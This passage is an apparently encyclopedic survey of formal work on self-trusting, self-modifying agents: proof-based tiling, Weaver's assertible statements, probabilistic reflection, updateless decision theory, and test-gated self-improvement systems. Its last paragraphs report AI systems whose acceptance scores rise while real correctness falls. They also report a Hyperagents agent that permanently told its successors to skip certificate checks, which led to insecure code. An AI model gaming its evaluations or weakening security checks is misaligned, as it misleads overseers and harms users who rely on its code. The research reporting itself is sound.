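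A later method, model polymorphism, gives the countdown a definite meaning. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented it for higher-order logic (HOL), which many computer proof checkers use. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. The designers need to justify the replacement mechanism only once if updates don't change it, but if an update may change it, they need a kind of trust that each version can pass on to the next.

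The method relies on strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. If such a cardinal exists, the sets below it form a model of the logic, meaning a structure in which all its axioms hold. Everything provable from those axioms is then true in the model. Similarly, assuming t + 1 nested inaccessibles lets one prove that whatever is provable by assuming only t of them is true, at least for the safety statements that matter here.

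The operating system installs an update only with a proof that, for every number t, the existence of t nested inaccessibles implies that the new version and any later versions it permits will behave safely for t updates. To verify the current version for t + 1 updates, its designers assume t + 1 inaccessibles. They can then trust the new version's proof, which guarantees safety for t updates assuming only t inaccessibles. Each update reduces both the number of updates left and the number of inaccessibles assumed by one, so the next version can use the same requirement.

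Unlike in parametric polymorphism, the agent doesn't have to believe in a mysterious number. It proves a statement about every t, where t counts actual updates. But to use that statement for every t, the designers have to assume nested inaccessibles of every finite depth. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this assumption holds in a model of set theory that one can build from a Mahlo cardinal, which is a still larger kind of cardinal. Set theorists often make such assumptions, but the ordinary axioms can't prove them, and by Gödel's theorem some stronger assumption outside the agent's system is unavoidable.

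Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs in the HOL4 theorem prover but left building a self-modifying system for later. Milawa, an existing theorem prover, could already replace its entire proof checker, but only with one that accepts no new theorems. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested that model polymorphism could let a prover accept a stronger checker, as long as the checker's theorems were proven true.

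### Weaver's assertible statements

By this point researchers had ways around both the obstacle and the paradox. The forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* observes that people were still dissatisfied but had not explained well what more they wanted. One concern it names is self-trust. Weaver had examined this in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, using a machine that may act only once it has proved some statement A in its theory S. He describes four ways for it to get stuck:

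- **Naturalistic trust.** The machine's assistant also reasons in S and reports a proof of A. The machine can't act until it has checked the entire proof itself.
- **Reflective trust.** The machine has a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A is too long to write out.
- **Reflectively coherent trust.** The machine has proved that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, but it can't prove that they all hold.
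- **Disjunctive trust.** The machine has proved "A is true or A is provable", but it can't conclude A.

Letting the machine treat "A is provable" as permission to do whatever A permits resolves the cases of the assistant and the very long proof, but the other two cases need something more. The 2013 draft claimed that Herreshoff's descending theories always allow the inference from "every case is provable" to "every case holds". Weaver proved that no consistent theory can do this if it contains PA and has mechanically recognisable axioms.

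His proof takes A(g) to be the statement "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If A(g) is true, S can verify it by calculation, so S proves A(g). If A(g) is false, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). This argument can be carried out in S, so S proves that every case A(g) is provable. If S could then infer that every case holds, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Herreshoff's T(n) can make a weaker inference, from "T(n+1) proves every case" to "every case holds", but it can't infer this from "T(n) proves every case".

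Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, "assertible", which means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The system includes the principle that if A, then A is assertible. It leaves out the converse, "if A is assertible, then A", because the converse would imply that all justifications are sound, including those that depend on the converse itself. The system also uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. The system consistently refutes the sentence "This sentence is not assertible", but adding either the converse or that assumption would produce a contradiction.

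An additional axiom states that the system's main axioms are assertible. The system can then show, by checking a proof line by line, that every theorem is assertible, because each step leads from assertible statements to another assertible one. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the system can't derive its consistency from the assertibility of its consistency.

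Weaver then lets "A is assertible" permit any action that A permits, which resolves all four cases. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that such a statement is assertible. Consistent arithmetic isn't enough to guarantee this. If the system starts from PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

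This covers a machine that receives advice, but a machine that rewrites itself must trust every future judgement of its new version, and for that Weaver needs something like κ. He introduces constants κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, each greater than the next. The first agent may act only if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ1 times, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that ...". The second agent needs κ2 layers. Whatever the second agent proves is assertible, which adds one layer to its κ2 and gives the κ1 layers the first agent needs. If the first agent can also prove that the second will take some action, it may switch the second agent on, and the chain continues in the same theory.

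No actual whole numbers could decrease forever as these constants do. But any proof uses only finitely many of the constants, and one can always choose numbers for those, so the constants introduce no contradiction. Weaver called the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubted that the problem as posed had a standard solution. The agents also learn little, since they can't remove the layers and conclude that the goal will be achieved. The derivation doesn't depend on what the goal is or when it must be achieved, so the agents appear free to keep leaving the button for their successors to press, forever.

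Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes alternatives to the standard logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's theorem by assuming less about what an agent knows or believes. Any logic that avoids the theorem must omit self-trust, self-referential sentences or one of the derivability conditions.

### The *Vingean Reflection* report

*Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, by Fallenstein and Soares, reviews the work on proof-based agents. MIRI's announcement, *New report* (2015), lists it as the fourth of six reports setting out the institute's research agenda.

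Fallenstein and Soares concluded that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not reflect the Vingean principle, whereas proof-based agents reason about their successors in general terms. They thought it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but considered proof-based agents the best formal model of such reasoning then available. They hoped that work on this model would lead to ideas for more realistic agents.

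Their button example somewhat supports that hope, because it requires only that each agent trust the next one enough, whatever the trust is based on. In their 2014 paper, they pointed out that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, is open to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox.

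## Replacing proof with probability or with tests

The probabilistic system that Fallenstein and Soares mentioned came out of an earlier MIRI workshop. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described it in a draft paper, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) introduces and excerpts. By Tarski's theorem, a language cannot define truth for its own sentences, but Christiano and colleagues showed that it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities an agent assigns to those sentences, including sentences about P. The agent can then reason about its own beliefs, provided it knows its probabilities only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

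### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

If the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the self-knowledge rule requires the agent to be certain of this. If the agent assigned 20% to the sentence "The agent assigns this sentence a probability of less than 30%", it would be certain that its probability was below 30%, and therefore that the sentence was true. It would then have to assign the sentence 100%. If it assigned 40%, it would be certain that the sentence was false and would have to assign it 0%.

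That leaves exactly 30%. An agent that knew this figure exactly would see that the sentence was false, so its beliefs would be inconsistent here too. But the rule gives the agent only ranges, and every range around 30% includes numbers above and below it. The agent can be certain that its probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and think there is a 30% chance that this probability is slightly below 30%. That is also the chance that the sentence is true, so the agent's beliefs are consistent.

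Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities can satisfy the rule for all sentences at once, but their proof gives no way to compute them.

Löb's theorem fails for beliefs of this kind. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong. To see where the proof breaks down, suppose an agent can prove "if φ has a probability of at least 98%, then φ". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a probability of at least 99%, then φ". If L has a probability of at least 99.1%, the agent can be practically certain that L's probability is at least 99%. Since the agent also believes L, it gives φ a probability of at least 98%, and φ follows. The same argument works for any figure above 99%, but not for 99% itself, because it needs a margin. L's probability is about 99%, so the agent can't conclude that L is true, and the proof stops.

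Such an agent can easily have some kinds of self-trust that PA can't. For example, it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 98%. So it can also prove "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 98%, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. PA can't prove the corresponding statement about its own proofs unless PA is inconsistent.

Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents would approve their successors, and the procrastination paradox is a reason for caution. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* examines it for agents that consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that gives probabilities for what programs will do, even programs that use the oracle. Each agent presses a button if it is less than certain that a later agent will. Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that agent n or a later agent presses the button. The probability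 that a later agent presses it would then also be below 1, so agent n would press it, which contradicts the oracle's answer. The oracle must therefore always give a probability of 1. But given that answer, no agent has a reason to press the button, and it is consistent that none of them ever does.

### New information and self-trust

Probability also brings the difficulty Yudkowsky mentioned, that new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion but not a proof. His and Herreshoff's 2013 draft illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 for a win and $10 for a loss. The bet is worth $30 on average (the draft mistakenly gives $25), so a parent that wants at least $20 would approve it. But if the successor proposes the bet only when it knows the coin has already lost, every bet it proposes pays $10.

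The parent therefore needs to know the expected value of an action *given that the successor has chosen it*, using whatever the successor knows by then, and not just the action's average value. A successor with the same goals would use the result of the coin toss to avoid bad bets, so its choice to take a bet should be evidence that the bet is good. The problem is showing that the parent can rely on this without working out the choice in advance.

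Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, provides part of what the parent needs. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as computation continues. A logical inductor has a form of self-trust. Its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability for that statement being above 70%, is at least about 70%, and it doesn't have to know what the later probability will be. This property holds approximately, and more closely as the inductor keeps running.

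However, this is trust in later beliefs, and tiling also requires trust in later choices. Extending this trust to choices requires a decision theory that fits logical induction, and Demski and colleagues' attempts to develop one have run into difficulties. Their main results therefore ignore limits on computation.

### Agents that choose as if in advance

Demski and colleagues define trust by preference instead of proof. One agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. By this standard, many ordinary agents don't trust their own later versions. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent compares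 losing $10 with losing nothing, and refuses. It therefore has a reason, before the flip, to rewrite itself into one that pays.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason. An updateless agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. It calculates expected utilities from its prior, the beliefs it had before making any observations.

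Dai proposed two versions, which differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

- **UDT 1.0** chooses one response at a time. If the agent gives probability q to its other choice being red, red is worth $5q and green is worth $10(1 − q). Red looks better whenever q is above two thirds, so an agent that expects itself to press red will press red.
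- **UDT 1.1** chooses a whole policy, meaning a response to every possible observation. It compares all four combinations of buttons and picks green both times.

The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1. It assumes "policy fairness", meaning that how well a policy does depends only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it modifies itself to behave that way.

**Theorem 1.** Under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification.

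For any such policy, there is another that produces the same outward behavior without the modification. For example, a robot that would have rewired itself with a soldering iron can pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would. By policy fairness, the two policies are equally good.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice in advance, which conflicts with the Vingean principle, and because no version of the agent has to trust another.

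An agent using UDT 1.0 leaves its other choices open, but a theorem about it has to exclude cases like the two buttons. "Policy coordination" excludes them by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately.

**Theorem 2.** Under policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

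Suppose the agent did modify itself. Policy fairness implies that the version of its policy without self-modification would be just as good overall. Policy coordination then implies that this version's response to the current observation would look at least as good as the self-modification, which is a contradiction. This proof allows for separate choices, but it depends almost entirely on policy coordination. Demski and colleagues themselves call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

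### How Theorem 3 derives self-trust

Theorem 3 comes closer to an agent that trusts itself because of how it makes decisions. It replaces the earlier assumptions with five others:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation. The new response can't be a further self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Modifying oneself to give a certain response is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and giving that response anyway.
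- **Faith in joint argmax.** Consider the pair of responses, one to each of two observations, that has the highest expected utility. The agent expects to do at least as well by relying on the description "whatever belongs to the best pair" for one of them as it would by naming the best pair outright.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the response it would choose separately for the other observation is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
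- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it chooses by the UDT 1.0 rule, although it need not know what it will choose.

**Theorem 3.** Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

Let m be an action that modifies the agent so that it gives the response r to some other observation. Let m′ be the action of pretending to do m. Write EU(x) for the expected utility of doing x now, and EU(x, y) for its expected utility supposing that the agent also gives the response y to the other observation. "Highest" refers to the best choice of x among actions that don't modify the agent and, where y appears as a variable, the best choice of y as well. The proof is then a chain:

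1. EU(m) = EU(m′, r), by fine-grained fairness.
2. This is at most the highest EU(x, r), because m′ is one of the options for x.
3. This is at most the highest EU(x, y), because r is one of the options for y.
4. This is at most the highest EU(x, *the response that belongs to the best pair*), by faith in joint argmax.
5. This equals the highest EU(x, *whatever UDT 1.0 chooses*), by action coordination.
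6. This equals the highest EU(x), because the agent already knows that it uses UDT 1.0, so supposing it changes nothing.

The self-modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. In the two-button case, step 5 of the chain fails. If the agent expects to press red on one occasion, it will choose red on the other, even though pressing green both times is best. It would correctly prefer to press green now and modify itself to press green again.

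Step 4 matters most for the problem of trusting a successor. In the earlier steps, the agent compares particular responses. In step 4, it has to value a response it knows only by description, much as a proof-based parent has to approve actions it knows only as "whatever the successor proves safe". Faith in joint argmax thus has the same role here as the soundness schema had for the proof-based parent. Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out, but Demski and colleagues assume it without deriving it from anything simpler.

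They acknowledge that this assumption is strong. The agent must know exactly how good its future choice will be, or overestimate it, even if it doesn't know what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Allowing overestimates also limits what the theorem guarantees, because an agent that is too optimistic about its future choices can satisfy the assumption and leave itself unchanged when a modification would have done more good.

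The limit of one changed response is also severe, because real changes to a program usually affect its behavior in many situations. Demski and colleagues think they can relax this limit considerably, but expect some restriction to remain for agents that learn. If a modification changes an agent's behavior forever, the agent can't observe all the consequences in any finite time, so it can't learn how good such modifications are.

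The theorem also doesn't account for limited computation. The agent has to calculate expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' framework might provide a consistent basis for this, but nobody could run it on a real computer. Logical induction is computable in principle, but it fits badly with updatelessness, because a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything and an updateless agent that relied on them would make almost arbitrary choices.

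Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use later calculations the way UDT 1.1 can already use evidence. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows the agent some practice flips. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the bias, and pays when the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them. This is hard to extend to calculations because it isn't clear what should count as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer.

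One could treat the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation, but a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is too long to be one of those sentences. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished variant, Bayesian Logical Induction, deals with this size problem. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto did not produce a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues consider the version of UDT it did produce poor. They conjecture that further conditions on the agent's beliefs will yield a tiling theorem.

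### Accepting changes on test results

Developers of current self-improving systems mostly test changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is named partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but drops the proof requirement. It rewrites the code that directs a language model, keeps an archive of versions, and judges them by their benchmark results.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes several related designs. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well a version's descendants will do, which is closer to the concern behind tiling than scoring only the version itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. STOP accepts changes to its code based only on benchmark performance.

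There are good reasons to use an outside test. In the 2023 and 2024 studies that Zhang and colleagues review, language models that revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often did worse. Those models were much weaker than current ones, but a system's approval of its own changes is still poor evidence if the same mistakes affect both the changes and the approval.

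*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can be perfect. It models the test as a gate, a program that compares a proposed version with the current one and always halts with a decision to accept or reject. Suppose that a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise, and that the current version scores 0. One can write a new version that contains its own code and runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts, the new version outputs 0 and isn't an improvement. If the gate rejects, the new version outputs 1 and is an improvement. Every gate therefore either accepts some change that isn't an improvement or rejects one that is.

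Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single decision, this result is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. They extend it to gates that only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and to gates that use random numbers. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

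This differs from the Löbian obstacle, although both depend on self-reference. Moser and colleagues' theorem rules out a gate that, for every possible program, accepts every improvement and no bad changes. A gate can easily avoid accepting bad changes if it may reject some improvements. It could reject everything or, more usefully, accept a change only with a proof of improvement in a sound theory. The second gate rejects infinitely many real improvements but accepts some. Amin's interpreter requires a different proof, that existing programs will behave as before, so it doesn't have to decide whether a change is an improvement.

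The Löbian obstacle remains even if the gate is allowed to miss some improvements, because an agent reasoning in the gate's own theory still can't prove in general that whatever the gate accepts is an improvement. The obstacle can arise with a single successor whose code the agent knows completely, and it doesn't require a trick program. A stronger theory would let the agent approve that successor, but no program can satisfy both of Moser and colleagues' requirements.

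Limits on testing restore a partial guarantee. If the gate tests a fixed number of proposals, each for at most a set number of steps, it can try them all. It then accepts only changes that raise the score within the time limit, and finds one if the list contains any. The trick program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows.

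But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises at every step while the true score, the number of tasks the program would eventually solve, falls. In an example with ten tasks, the first program solves all ten correctly but too slowly, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program solve one task within the limit and get another wrong. After five updates, both scores are 5. This happens without any attempt to fool the test. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

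Similar failures have already appeared in practice. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cite a finding that the scores used to accept changes can rise while correctness on outside tests falls. They also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can revise both a second agent and its own method of making revisions. Some of the benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which led the first agent to add a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A longer time limit would not expose a flaw like this unless the tests also checked the code's security.
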